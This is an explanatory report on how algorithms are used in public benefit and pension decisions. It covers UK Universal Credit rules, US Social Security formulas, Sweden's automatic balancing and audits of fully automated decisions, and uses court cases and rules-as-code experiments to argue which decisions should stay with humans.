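# Algorithmic decisions on public benefits and pensions, and which decisions should stay human

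## The steps of a benefit decision and the kinds of algorithm used in them

Public benefits are payments and services that a state provides to people who meet certain legal conditions, such as a pension from a given age, an allowance for each child, or support during unemployment. For every applicant, someone has to establish whether the conditions are met and how much is due. Agencies began using computers for parts of this work in the 1960s, and in several countries computers now issue millions of decisions a year without an official looking at the case. Hardly anyone wants clerks to go back to calculating pensions by hand, or proposes that a computer should take a child from its parents. People disagree about the many decisions between these two extremes, and about why taking a child is so different from calculating a pension.

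A benefit claim involves many decisions, and most claims include both *bound* and *discretionary* ones. In a bound decision, the law fully determines the answer once someone has established the facts. In a discretionary decision, the law leaves the official a choice or requires a judgement of the individual case.

### One claim, from application to recovery

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, is a convenient example because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes the instructions its officials have to follow. The chapters of DWP's *Advice for decision making* (2013, last updated November 2026) run from claims through revision, suspension and appeal to overpayments. Such instructions are good evidence of the questions officials are supposed to ask, but much weaker evidence of how carefully officials ask them when other cases are waiting.

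In law, the Secretary of State decides every claim. No minister could do that personally, as the Court of Appeal accepted in *Carltona* (1943), so trained officials decide in the minister's name. According to DWP's *Principles of Decision Making and Evidence*, these officials are not independent and must apply approved guidance. They must consider the evidence, establish the facts from it, and apply the law to those facts.

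Much of the evidence comes from the claimant, by letter, telephone or interview. DWP prefers documents, with an exception for victims of domestic violence, who often have none to show. Other facts come from another agency's files. For Jobseeker's Allowance, which depends on past contributions, officials normally fetch the contribution record from the tax authority and assume it is correct unless someone disputes it. Dutch child benefit relies much more heavily on data from other agencies. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how, when a birth is registered with the municipality, the child's data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares an application. In a standard case the parents only have to check it.

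The official then settles any disputed facts on the balance of probability, by deciding whether each is more likely than not to be true. A person with more than £16,000 in savings cannot normally get Universal Credit. Comparing two numbers needs no judgement, but establishing how much someone has can. In one of DWP's examples, a man declares £20,000, learns that he is not entitled, and claims again four weeks later, saying he has spent it all. He can produce no evidence of any spending, so the official decides that he still has the money. In another example, a woman says she reported a rise in her maintenance payments in a letter, which nobody can find. She says the letter also mentioned her son leaving home, and the file shows that someone removed the child's share of her award at about that time. The official infers that the letter existed and believes her, although a program that searched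 the file for a record of the disclosure would have found none.

So a decision can be bound and still rest on a judgement made a step earlier. An agency that programs its computer to accept every declared figure, or every figure from a tax file, still makes that judgement, but once, in advance, for everybody.

Testing entitlement mixes the two kinds of decision more obviously. DWP lists the basic conditions for Universal Credit: the person must be at least 18, below the qualifying age for State Pension Credit, in Great Britain and not receiving education, and must have accepted a "claimant commitment", an agreed list of obligations. A date of birth settles the two age conditions. But the award also depends on whether the claimant is single, and two unmarried people count as a couple if they are "living together as a married couple", a phrase that no statute defines.

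Under the chapter on couples in DWP's *Universal Credit* guide, officials first ask whether the two people share a household. Sharing a dwelling is not enough, since lodgers and students may live together and split the gas bill without forming a household. If the two do share a household, the official compares their whole relationship with a marriage. Possible signs include mutual love, faithfulness, children, a shared surname, endurance and devotion, but none is decisive. Two people may count as a couple even if they keep their money apart or are unhappy together. According to the chapter, "There is more to the determination than the cold, observable facts." In one worked example, Louise moves into the home of Andy, who uses a wheelchair, to act as his paid carer. She cooks for him and lives there for all but three weeks of the year, but they keep separate finances and do not socialise together.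 The official finds that they share a household but are not a couple.

A program could count indicators. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, mentions a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that compared the water use at an address with the number of people claiming to live there. High water use is some evidence of an extra resident but no evidence of devotion, so an agency that based its decision on water use alone would be applying a different test from the one in the law.

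"Good cause" is a similar phrase. Claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work, may lose it if they miss a medical examination without good cause. Legislation does not define the term. Under case law, as DWP summarises it, the test is whether the facts would probably have led a reasonable person to act as the claimant did, given factors such as the person's health, the information they had and delays in the post. For example, a man with back pain says that he could not travel to his examination by bus, but he takes a bus about as far every day to eat at his parents' house, so the official does not accept the excuse. American food assistance also uses the phrase. Under State of Connecticut guidance, workers consider all the facts, including the employer's account, when someone claims good cause for leaving a job, and record why they did or did not impose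 a penalty. Under New Hampshire DHHS's *Good Cause for Failure to Participate*, a district supervisor makes the final decision in questionable cases.

Calculating the amount is easier than the earlier steps, at least in principle. It is a standard allowance, plus additions for children, childcare or housing, minus deductions for income, and the official has no discretion over it.

The agency then has to notify the claimant, and the decision does not take full effect until it does. The Department for Communities' *Principles of decision making and Evidence* (2017), the Northern Irish version of the same guidance, allows staff to issue the notice "either clerically or by computer". The notice gives the result, the amount and the time limit for asking the department to reconsider. If it gives no reasons, the claimant has a month to ask for them in writing, and the department should reply within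 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. Explaining a decision informally is a different task from filling in a standard letter, which a computer can do. The official is to make the explanation personal, address the claimant's own points and make sure the claimant understands the decision, even if they disagree with it.

Review takes three forms. The department may revise a decision that was wrong, supersede it with a new one (for instance, because circumstances have changed), or defend it before a tribunal. Claimants can appeal only against the outcome. If a woman loses her award because an official has found that she lives with a partner, she appeals against the loss of the award, even though the hearing will be about whether she lives with a partner.

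Doubts may also arise about an award already being paid. Under DWP's *Suspending Universal Credit*, the official must first consider whether stopping the money would cause hardship. If entitlement is "indisputably" in doubt, the official can suspend payment at once. If the circumstances are merely suspicious, the claimant first gets at least 14 days to supply evidence. The claim closes if the claimant has not replied one calendar month and one day after the suspension, subject to a last check for vulnerability and, in exceptional cases, extra time. A calendar program can count the month, but it cannot judge hardship, suspicion or vulnerability. DWP's *Suspension and termination guide* reserves suspension for trained officers who can give a reasoned account of what they weighed, since a court may ask for it.

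Recovering an overpayment has the same structure. The amount is what the agency paid minus what it owed, but the facts behind it may be in dispute. In DWP's example, a claimant says he never noticed an occupational pension of £1,000 a month arriving in his bank account. The official finds this inherently improbable and decides the department can recover the money.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

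Agencies use different kinds of programs at these steps. A *rule-based algorithm* applies conditions and formulas that people have written, usually taken from law. If it refuses a claim because savings exceed £16,000, someone can in principle point to the line of code and the regulation behind it. A *statistical model* scores cases using patterns in past ones. Its developers give it old files and their outcomes, and it adjusts automatically until its scores match those outcomes reasonably well. It then estimates how likely the same outcome is in a new case. *Technology and Public Law* gives the example of Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, an American tool for identifying child-welfare cases with a high probability of serious injury or death.

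Such a score may show that a file resembles files that turned out to be fraudulent, but it does not settle the legal question of whether this claimant committed fraud. Zajko finds that simple rules suit many eligibility tests, while agencies use machine learning to flag possible fraud and risks to children. He also observes that people now call almost any automation "AI", which blurs the difference. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that the systems in use range from fixed decision trees to risk scores and large language models.

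*Technology and Public Law* treats learned models as a greater worry for the rule of law than rules written by people, because learned models are opaque and can absorb bias from old data. That seems right, but written rules can be opaque too. Zouridis and colleagues examined two Dutch systems, for child benefit and income tax, in which programmers had added to old software for so many years that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules.

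Programs also differ in how their results are used. In *decision support*, an official receives a score, a recommendation or a draft and formally makes the decision. A *fully automated decision* goes out without any official looking at the case.

The kind of algorithm a program uses does not determine how much it decides. A computer issues Dutch speeding fines on its own, using a very simple formula that sets a fixed amount for a given excess over the limit. A complex risk model may only show a number to a social worker. Simple rules can also be limited to giving advice, as they were for Dutch student grants around 1980. Statistical models that grant or refuse a benefit by themselves are harder to find. They come closer to acting alone when they select cases. The Dutch tax administration used written risk rules to pick the returns that an official would check, and Zouridis and colleagues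 report that it planned to replace those rules with data analysis. The official still decides each selected return but does not choose which returns are selected.

### From the counter to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the best-known account of how agencies came to automate their decisions. It starts with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has real freedom in what to give or impose. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had this freedom. They knew many of the students, estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an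 education.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating each step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level bureaucracy*. A Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment in great detail. Staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. Once students entered their own data, the typists began to disappear too, leaving a *system-level bureaucracy* of designers, managers and help-desk staff, in which nobody routinely handles individual cases.

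Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could hear what had happened. A new law then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, and cameras and a central computer took over. Bovens and Zouridis write that the law no longer allowed a prosecutor to lower the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing.

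They argue that law is easier to automate when it has an if/then structure than when it names goals and interests for an official to weigh. This fits the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions. But in both of their cases, legislatures rewrote the law to suit automation. Whether a decision is bound is therefore partly a political choice, which makes limiting automation to bound decisions a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

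Discretion moves to the people who turn statutes into software, who must choose definitions and decide what vague terms mean for every case at once. The student-grant system, for example, used an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected. Bovens and Zouridis accept that the new systems removed the prejudices of individual officials, but they worry about rigidity. Their remedies include hardship clauses and public access to the decision trees. They also cite a Dutch study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that legal quality rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. This over-reliance is an early recorded example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The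 finding led Bovens and Zouridis to suggest that the halfway stage, with an official at a screen, may be the worst of the three.

The claim rests on only two Dutch agencies and is limited to "decision factories" that process routine cases in bulk. It leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. Even in decision factories, front-line staff kept some room for interpretation, though it had become harder to see, according to later research by Jorna and Wagenaar that Zouridis and colleagues cite. Zouridis and colleagues also report that in 2014 the computer decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications and civil servants decided the rest. A case went to a civil servant if it was flagged for fraud, or if it had a foreign element for which the data were missing or the law was too expensive to program. These reasons were practical, so a legally simple case could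 still go to an official because a child was born abroad.

### The stages of a child-protection case

Child protection is the usual example of work that should stay with people, and it too consists of several decisions. It begins when a teacher, doctor, neighbour or relative tells the authorities that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. In the next step, called *screening*, a worker decides whether to investigate, using the caller's account and any agency records, usually with little time. If the case goes forward, a social worker investigates by visiting the home and talking to the child, the parents, and the school or doctor. Many investigations end with no further action or with an offer of help.

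*Removal* means taking the child out of the parents' care by order of an authority or court. In an emergency, removal may come before the court hearing, which follows soon afterwards. Otherwise the agency applies to the court, which hears the parents and decides whether to make an order. The court may decide at later hearings whether the child goes home.

Very little of the decision to place a child in care can be reduced to a formula. Under the Children Act 1989, which applies in England and Wales, a court may place a child in care only if the child is suffering or likely to suffer "significant harm", and the harm must stem from the care the parents give or from the child being beyond their control. The court must then also consider what would be best for the child. The benefits test of "living together as a married couple" is vague too, but it concerns how two people live now or lived in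 the past, while "likely to suffer" requires a forecast about one family. An agency that underpays a pension can also correct its mistake by sending the arrears, but no one can restore a year of childhood lost to a wrong decision about care.

Statistical models are designed to forecast, which is why agencies have tried risk scores in this field, mostly at the screening stage. A rule that only a judge may order removal does not limit that use, because the rule applies at the end of the process and the score affects which families enter it.

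## How pension and benefit amounts are calculated by rule

The amount of a state pension is a bound decision, meaning that rules determine the result and leave officials almost no discretion, unlike in a child-protection case. Legislators and programmers had to make many choices to reduce the decision to rules, and most of those choices are visible in the arithmetic.

### A US retirement pension

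Social Security, the main public pension system in the United States, pays benefits to about 71.6 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*, a guide for Congress updated in November 2026, explains the calculation, which is the same for every worker. To qualify, a worker generally needs 40 credits. In 2027 a worker gets one credit for each $1,970 of earnings subject to Social Security tax, up to four credits a year, so ten years of work are normally enough.

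The Social Security Administration (SSA) first converts a worker's past earnings to a more recent wage level. It adjusts each year's earnings in proportion to the change in the national average wage between that year and the year the worker turned 60. The average wage rose from $32,155 in 2000 to $41,674 in 2010, so a worker who earned $20,000 in 2000 and turned 60 in 2010 gets credit for $25,921. Earnings from age 60 onwards count at face value. Earnings above a yearly maximum ($192,300 in 2027) do not count, because the worker pays no Social Security tax on them.

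SSA then adds up the 35 highest years of indexed earnings, divides the total by 420 months and drops the cents. For anyone who worked fewer than 35 years, the missing years count as zero.

Next come the three bands. For someone who turns 62 in 2027, the basic pension is 90% of the first $1,340 of average monthly earnings, 32% of the part between $1,340 and $8,077, and 15% of anything above that. A worker with an average of $5,825 would get:

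- 0.90 × $1,340 = $1,206.00
- 0.32 × ($5,825 − $1,340) = $1,435.20
- total: $2,641.20 a month

The same average appears in the Social Security Administration (SSA)'s *Benefit Calculation Examples for Workers Retiring in 2026*, where it produces $2,609.80. The difference of $31.40 comes entirely from the band limits, which were $1,286 and $7,749 for people turning 62 in 2026. SSA calculates these limits by formula, so no official chooses them. Its *Automatic Determinations* explains that SSA multiplies the 1979 limits, $180 and $1,085, by the growth in average wages since 1977. For the first limit in 2026, $180 × 69,846.57 ÷ 9,779.44 is $1,285.59, which SSA rounds to $1,286. Congress set the three percentages in law, and they change only if it amends that law.

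The last step depends on when the worker chooses to claim, which is the only real choice in the calculation. The full retirement age is 67 for anyone born in 1960 or later. Each month of claiming before then reduces the benefit by five-ninths of 1% for the first 36 months and by five-twelfths of 1% after that. Claiming at 62 therefore reduces the $2,641.20 by 30%, to $1,848 after rounding down to a whole dollar. Waiting until 70 adds 8% for each year after 67, which raises the $2,641.20 to $3,275 before any increases for inflation.

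These adjustments are meant to leave the lifetime total about the same for people of average life expectancy, whenever they claim. Whether waiting pays off for a particular claimant depends on how long they live, which SSA does not try to predict. A computer can do the work largely because Congress used an average for everyone, avoiding the individual forecast that a care order requires.

The bands also build a judgment about fairness into the formula by replacing a larger share of earnings for lower earners. In Congressional Research Service examples of hypothetical workers born in 1960, the basic pension replaces 83% of average earnings for the lowest earner and 29% for someone who always earned the taxable maximum. Under the 35-year rule, if the medium earner in these examples loses the seven best-paid years, the average includes one year of zero earnings and the pension falls by 9.8%.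 The top earner's pension falls by 2.5%. The formula ignores the reason for the gap, so seven years spent caring for a parent count the same as seven years spent sailing. An official with discretion might treat those two people differently, but Congress has given no official that power over retirement pensions.

SSA calculates a disabled worker's pension using the same bands, but usually with fewer years of earnings. It must first decide whether the person meets the medical conditions, and wage indexing doesn't help with that decision.

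### A Universal Credit award

Calculating a means-tested benefit such as Universal Credit requires much more information, and this has to be done every month. The British government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* gives the amounts that apply until April 2027. Suppose a single parent aged 30 has one child, born in 2020, and pays £600 in rent, all of which Universal Credit covers. She takes home £1,200 a month, has £8,000 in savings and is repaying an old overpayment.

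| Step | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Standard allowance, single person aged 25 or over | £424.90 |
| Amount for the child | £303.94 |
| Rent | £600.00 |
| Maximum award | £1,328.84 |
| Reduction for earnings: 55% of (£1,200 − £427) | −£425.15 |
| Reduction for savings: 8 × £4.35 | −£34.80 |
| Award | £868.89 |
| Repayment, at the 15% limit | −£63.74 |
| Payment | £805.15 |

The £427 is her *work allowance*, the amount she can earn before her award starts to fall. Parents and people whose health limits their ability to work get this allowance. Hers would be £710 if her award included nothing for rent. Above the allowance, the *taper* reduces her award by 55p for each extra pound she earns, according to PocketWise's online guide *Universal Credit UK*. A healthy single person without children has no work allowance, so the taper starts at the first pound of earnings.

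The repayment comes out at the end. It can take at most 15% of the standard allowance, where the limit used to be 25%.

DWP ignores the first £6,000 of savings, then treats every £250 above that, "or part thereof", as producing £4.35 a month. That is a return of about 21% a year, which no ordinary savings account pays, so the rule makes more sense as a way of getting people to spend their savings before relying on the state than as an estimate of investment income. One more pound in this woman's account would start a ninth £250 step and cost her another £4.35 a month. At the £16,000 limit, the loss reaches £174 a month.

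Some policy changes require only a very small change to the formula. Until April 2026, most families received no universal credit amount for a third child born after April 2017. The January version of the government's table still makes payment for some later children depend on "an exception or transitional provision". The Child Poverty Action Group's *Universal credit rates* (2026), from its handbook for advisers, lists the £303.94 for "all subsequent children". A programmer would have had to remove one condition, and a family with three young children would be over £300 a month better off.

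The amount for people too ill to work or prepare for work now depends on when they claimed. People already claiming before the change get £429.80 a month, and most new claimants get £217.26. The Department for Work and Pensions described this in *Over 12 million pensioners to receive £575 State Pension boost* (2026) as a way of "tackling perverse incentives". Terminally ill people and those with certain severe conditions get the higher amount whenever they claim, so someone still has to decide who qualifies.

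### How the amounts change each year

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American payment for elderly and disabled people with very little income. Its monthly maximum for one person rises from $994 in 2026 to $1,029 in 2027, an increase set by a price index for urban workers' spending. According to MundoNow's *Social Security Rises 3.6% in 2027* (2026), the index averaged 317.265 in the third quarter of 2025 and 328.746 in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 3.6%.

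The Social Security Administration calculates the new monthly payment from an unrounded annual amount, which is $11,929.46 for 2026. It raises this amount by 3.6% to $12,358.92, divides by 12 and rounds down to $1,029. Multiplying the 2026 monthly payment of $994 by 1.036 and rounding down would give the same result this year, but using the unrounded amount means that cents dropped in one year still count in the next year's calculation.

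Once Congress has chosen an index, the rule fixes the whole calculation, but people disagree about which index to use. Older Americans spend more on healthcare than younger ones, and healthcare costs have tended to rise faster than other prices. In CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026), an advocacy group for pensioners argues for an index based on what elderly people buy. Both indexes measure something real, so better arithmetic cannot settle the choice between them. It depends on whose costs the pension ought to follow and what taxpayers can afford.

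Britain uses different rules for different benefits. The responsible minister reviews the rates every autumn, and McFadden (2026), in *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, announced the result for April 2027. The main state pensions go up by 3.9% under the "triple lock", a political commitment to raise them by the highest of price growth, earnings growth and 2.5%. Most working-age and disability benefits go up by 3.5%, in line with prices. The basic Universal Credit allowance is outside the review because an Act of 2025 requires it to rise faster than prices until 2029–30.

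*Podwyżka zasiłków. O ile wzrośnie Universal Credit?* (Polish Express, 2026), a guide for Polish speakers in Britain, explains the steps in that Act. The allowance had to be 2.3% higher in 2026 than inflation alone would have made it, and must be 3.1% higher in 2027. For a single person aged 25 or over, the calculation starts from the 2025 rate of £400.14. Applying price rises of 3.8% and 3.5% and the 3.1% supplement gives £400.14 × 1.038 × 1.035 × 1.031, or £443.21. *December 2026 benefit and pension payment dates plus cost of living support* (Toth, 2026) reports the same figure as the new rate.

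Polish Express notes that disability and carers' benefits must at least keep up with prices, but ministers may raise child benefit by less than inflation or freeze it. The benefit cap, a ceiling on the total that many working-age households can receive, was outside the formal review for 2026–27. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 26th November 2025* (2025) records that the government kept it at £1,835 a month for a family outside London. A family already at the ceiling gains nothing when its allowances go up. The £6,000 and £16,000 savings limits did not change in 2026 either. Keeping these limits fixed while prices rise makes the rules stricter, even though no one has amended them.

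Two formulas can also each work as intended but have a combined effect that requires ministers to step in. The April 2027 increase raises the full new state pension to £13,036.40 a year, which for the first time is above the income at which people start to pay income tax. Toth reports that the government has promised that pensioners with no other income will not have to pay the tax.

### Formulas that can cut everyone's pension

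Annual increases are fairly easy to leave to a formula. Sweden's parliament went further around 2000 by setting up a pension system that can reduce everybody's pension without a new vote.

Workers' contributions earn them credits in individual accounts, although most of the money goes straight to current pensioners. Accounts normally grow with average income. Pensions in payment grow with average income too, less 1.6 percentage points, because the initial pension already includes that much growth in advance. If the workforce shrinks or the reserve funds lose value, these promises may exceed what the system can pay. The pension agency therefore calculates a *balance ratio* every year:

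balance ratio = (contribution asset + reserve funds) ÷ pension liability

The liability is everything the system owes to workers and pensioners. The contribution asset is an estimate of the value of the flow of contributions. It equals one year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying a krona in and receiving it as a pension, which is roughly three decades.

If the ratio falls below 1, automatic balancing starts. Suppose average income rises by 4% and the ratio is 0.99. Under the original rule, accounts are multiplied by 1.04 × 0.99, so they grow by about 3% instead of 4%. Pensions in payment grow by about 1.3% instead of 2.4%. When income growth is weak, the same multiplication makes pensions fall. When the ratio rises above 1 again, accounts and pensions grow faster than average income until they reach the level they would have had without balancing.

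The financial crisis tested this almost at once. The reserve funds lost a great deal of value in 2008, and the ratio for that year was about 0.967, which would have cut pensions by around 4.5% in 2010, an election year. In 2009 Parliament changed the definition to use a three-year average of the reserve funds' value, which raised the ratio to 0.983 and reduced the cut to 3.0%. Pensions fell by another 4.3% in 2011 and by 2.7% in 2014. Governments offset part of the loss by lowering pensioners' taxes. A later reform permanently softened the mechanism so that only a third of any shortfall now affects a given year's adjustment. For example, a ratio of 0.99 is treated as about 0.997.

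The Swedish formula lowered pensions three times, which elected politicians rarely do on purpose, and the system regained its balance. It therefore seems too harsh to conclude that automatic formulas fail once they start cutting pensions. But the formula was still subject to politics, since Parliament voted for it in advance and rewrote it when the result looked too severe.

Other parliaments have intervened more bluntly. In 2008 Germany suspended, for two years, a part of its pension formula that held increases down, so pensions rose by 1.1% that summer instead of about 0.5%. A year later, when wages looked likely to fall, it ruled out any cut in nominal pensions. In 2018 it set a minimum level for pensions relative to wages, and in December 2025 it extended that minimum to 2031. Britain suspended the earnings part of the triple lock for the April 2022 increase. Average earnings had jumped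 by about 8%, largely because workers were returning from pandemic furlough, and Parliament instead raised pensions by 3.1%, in line with prices.

The United States has no equivalent of the Swedish mechanism, so its pension formula sets full benefits whether or not there is money to pay them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the retirement trust fund is on course to run out in 2032, after which revenue would cover about 78% of promised benefits. Unless Congress acts, the reduction will come all at once, whereas the Swedish rule starts with small cuts as soon as the accounts no longer balance.

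In all these countries the affected group was enormous and newspapers reported the percentage, so voters could object and legislators could respond. A formula that treats a small group badly gets far less attention.

### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit works in monthly *assessment periods*, each starting on the day of the month when the person first became entitled. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which sends the data to DWP, and the computer counts what the claimant received during the period.

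Danielle Johnson was one of four single mothers who challenged this in court. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month, and a new assessment period also began at the end of the month. When the last day fell on a weekend or public holiday, she was paid early, in the period that already contained the previous month's pay. The computer then recorded double earnings in one period and none in the next.

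Leaving aside her savings and repayment, the parent in the worked example loses money when two salaries fall in the same period. In two ordinary months, her earnings reduce her award by £425.15 a month, or £850.30 in total. If both salaries fall in the first period, the reduction is 55% of (£2,400 − £427), which is £1,085.15, and there is no reduction in the second. She is £234.85 worse off over the two months because she can't use her work allowance in the month without earnings. Her income also varies sharply, while her rent stays the same.

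The High Court found for the women in 2019, holding that DWP had misread the regulations, which refer to income earned "in respect of" a period. In *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal thought DWP had read the regulations correctly, but it still ruled for the women. DWP had argued that an automated system needs simple, clear rules and that an exception would be expensive and complicated to build. Lady Justice Rose accepted that such considerations matter, but she concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix a problem that was specific, predictable and recurring. The government changed the regulations that November so that DWP can move one of the two salaries into another period.

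The program had followed the regulations as the appeal judges read them. Testing the code against the law would have found no error, because the fault was in a rule whose authors had pictured paydays and periods that stay in step. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also went wrong over the timing of income, by spreading annual earnings evenly across fortnights.)

The courts have not required a remedy for every mismatch. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which would have exempted her from the benefit cap if her employer had paid her monthly instead of every four weeks. Each payment covered 64 hours, while the monthly threshold was equivalent to a little over 69, so the computer treated her as earning too little in eleven periods out of twelve. She won in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2021, leaving ministers to decide whether an exception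 was worth the extra complexity. Her treatment seems no less arbitrary than Johnson's, and the different outcomes mostly reflect how much unfairness judges will tolerate to keep a system simple.

### Different programmers, different law

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had a single interpretation of its regulations. Several experiments have examined what happens when people independently turn the same legal text into code.

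*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a very simple rule, a speed limit. The researchers gave 52 programmers the same speed limits and the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and asked them to write software that would issue tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The law does not specify whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds, so the programmers had to decide, which a police officer never needs to do in advance. One group worked from a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results varied less but were still not identical.

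Legal training may not be enough to prevent errors when people turn legislation into code. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) ran a two-week experiment in which people with legal training coded Australian legislation. Their versions became much more alike when they agreed on the key terms before starting, but they still interpreted the provisions differently. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams, six of which included legal experts, to build tools based on an American bankruptcy statute. Most of the tools gave wrong legal advice, typically by applying too harsh a standard, and the participants did not notice their errors. Adding a lawyer to the team did not reliably prevent these errors.

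None of these experiments used a benefit statute, and students or volunteers working for a few hours or weeks are a poor substitute for an agency that maintains its software for decades. But agencies make mistakes too. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language *Catala* so that lawyers could check code line by line against the statute. They found a bug in the French government's family benefits calculator when they rewrote the benefit rules in Catala.

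This is the main argument for "rules as code", the idea that governments should publish an official machine-readable version of a law alongside its text. Drafters would have to settle ambiguities openly, and could test a rule on thousands of imaginary claimants before it took effect. A test with real pay calendars would probably have exposed Johnson's problem. But the official code could come to replace the law, leaving a claimant who thinks the programmers misread the statute with nothing to appeal to.

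Writing such code by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models for the task. In *From Text to Structure*, Janatian and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to turn legislation into step-by-step decision paths. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60% of its paths as equal to or better than those made by people. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, Georgetown University's Beeck Center (2025) tested language models on American food assistance and Medicaid rules. The models did best with simple policies and detailed instructions, and access to the official policy documents improved their results. The Center concluded that people must review the output.

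Those models are several generations old, so the results probably understate what a current model can do with a benefits manual. More capable models should make fewer plain mistakes, such as using a wrong threshold or omitting an exception. They would not have helped Johnson, because even a flawless translation of the 2013 regulations would have counted both her salaries in one month. And where a statute leaves a term open, code written by a model has to apply one meaning, just as the programmers' code did, but the agency may not know that a choice was needed.

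## Audits and agency records of decisions made with no person involved

Sweden has had automated decisions since the 1970s. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports survey responses from 13 agencies. In 2019, these agencies made 148 million decisions about individuals and companies, 137 million of them in one of 112 automated processes. About 121 million decisions, or 82% of the total, were fully automated, and none of these used artificial intelligence.

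Many of these decisions had nothing to do with benefits. Sweden's social insurance, tax and transport agencies made 80% of the automated decisions, so the total includes tax assessments and learner's driving permits. The total is a good measure of how much routine work Swedish agencies have, but it does not reliably show how much computers decide about people's lives.

The auditors looked closely at parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits. Decisions had become faster and administrative costs had fallen in all three, but the auditors could show that automation was the reason only for parental benefit. They thought automation had made treatment somewhat more equal, because every case goes through the same automatic checks and the same criteria determine which cases officials examine. They advised the transport agency to consider automating more of its permit decisions.

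The auditors criticized the three agencies' controls. The agencies systematically tested whether their software worked but did little to check whether the fully automated decisions were correct. They reviewed too few of the cases with a high risk of fraud or error. Some decisions had no clear, readable documentation, and the tax agency needed to clarify who was responsible for its automated decisions.

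Auditors can use an agency's own records to check the number of decisions, their cost, the time taken and the documents on file. But they can't tell from those records whether a decision that nobody appealed was right or wrong. To find the wrong ones, someone has to reopen a sample of cases and work out what each person should have received. The Swedish National Audit Office found that the agencies did too little of this.

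### Which Swedish benefits the computer decides

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, gives more recent figures, broken down by benefit, in its 2026 report to the government, *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans*.

| Benefit | What the computer decides | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | About 74% of applications | The remaining applications |
| Payments to people in job programmes | About 70% of cases entirely, 25% partly | About 7% of cases entirely |
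| Child benefit | Most payments, and about 30% of the cases that drop out of the automatic stream | The other cases that drop out |
| Housing allowance for families and young people | About 90% of final reconciliations | All applications |
| Personal assistance for severely disabled people | About 50% of payment cases entirely, 20% partly | Whether the person is entitled |
| Care allowance for parents of disabled children | Nothing | All applications |
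| Requests to reconsider a decision | Nothing | All requests |

The percentages are approximate and count different things. Försäkringskassan has no agreed definition of the degree of automation, so adding up the percentages or using them to rank the benefits would be a mistake.

The same benefit can be automatic at one stage and manual at another. An official decides whether someone needs personal assistance with daily life, and the computer then handles many of the payments. This fits the distinction between discretionary and bound decisions quite well. Housing allowance fits less well because officials handle every application, even though it depends largely on income and housing costs, which seem as easy to calculate as parental benefit.

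Automation will probably grow slowly from here. Försäkringskassan blames outdated computer systems and says it has already automated the benefits with the largest volumes. The Swedish social insurance inspectorate reached a similar conclusion in January 2026. According to Försäkringskassan's (2026) summary of the inspectorate's report, the design of the rules and a shortage of reliable digital information also limit automation, and politicians may expect more than the agencies can deliver. *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026), a consultation response by Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter), cites the same report on the difficulty of automating benefits that involve judgement.

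Sweden's pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten, gives two examples of its fully automated decisions in *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom förmånshandläggningen* (2021): withdrawing a public pension and recalculating a pensioner's housing supplement when other income changes. The program uses existing data such as age, marital status and housing costs, and does not estimate how anyone is likely to behave. A weak point is that it depends on the agency learning that something has changed. In *Ändrade förhållanden* (2026), the national auditors at Riksrevisionen called the handling of changed circumstances in sickness compensation and housing supplements ineffective.

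The finding that no Swedish decision used artificial intelligence also does not cover how people are chosen for investigation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that the social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to flag people for fraud checks and later withdrew it.

### "Indisputable" cases in Finland and Norway

Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, publishes a list of 27 kinds of decision it makes without human input. It automates a decision only if the issues are "completely indisputable", and it excludes rules based on machine learning or statistical modelling.

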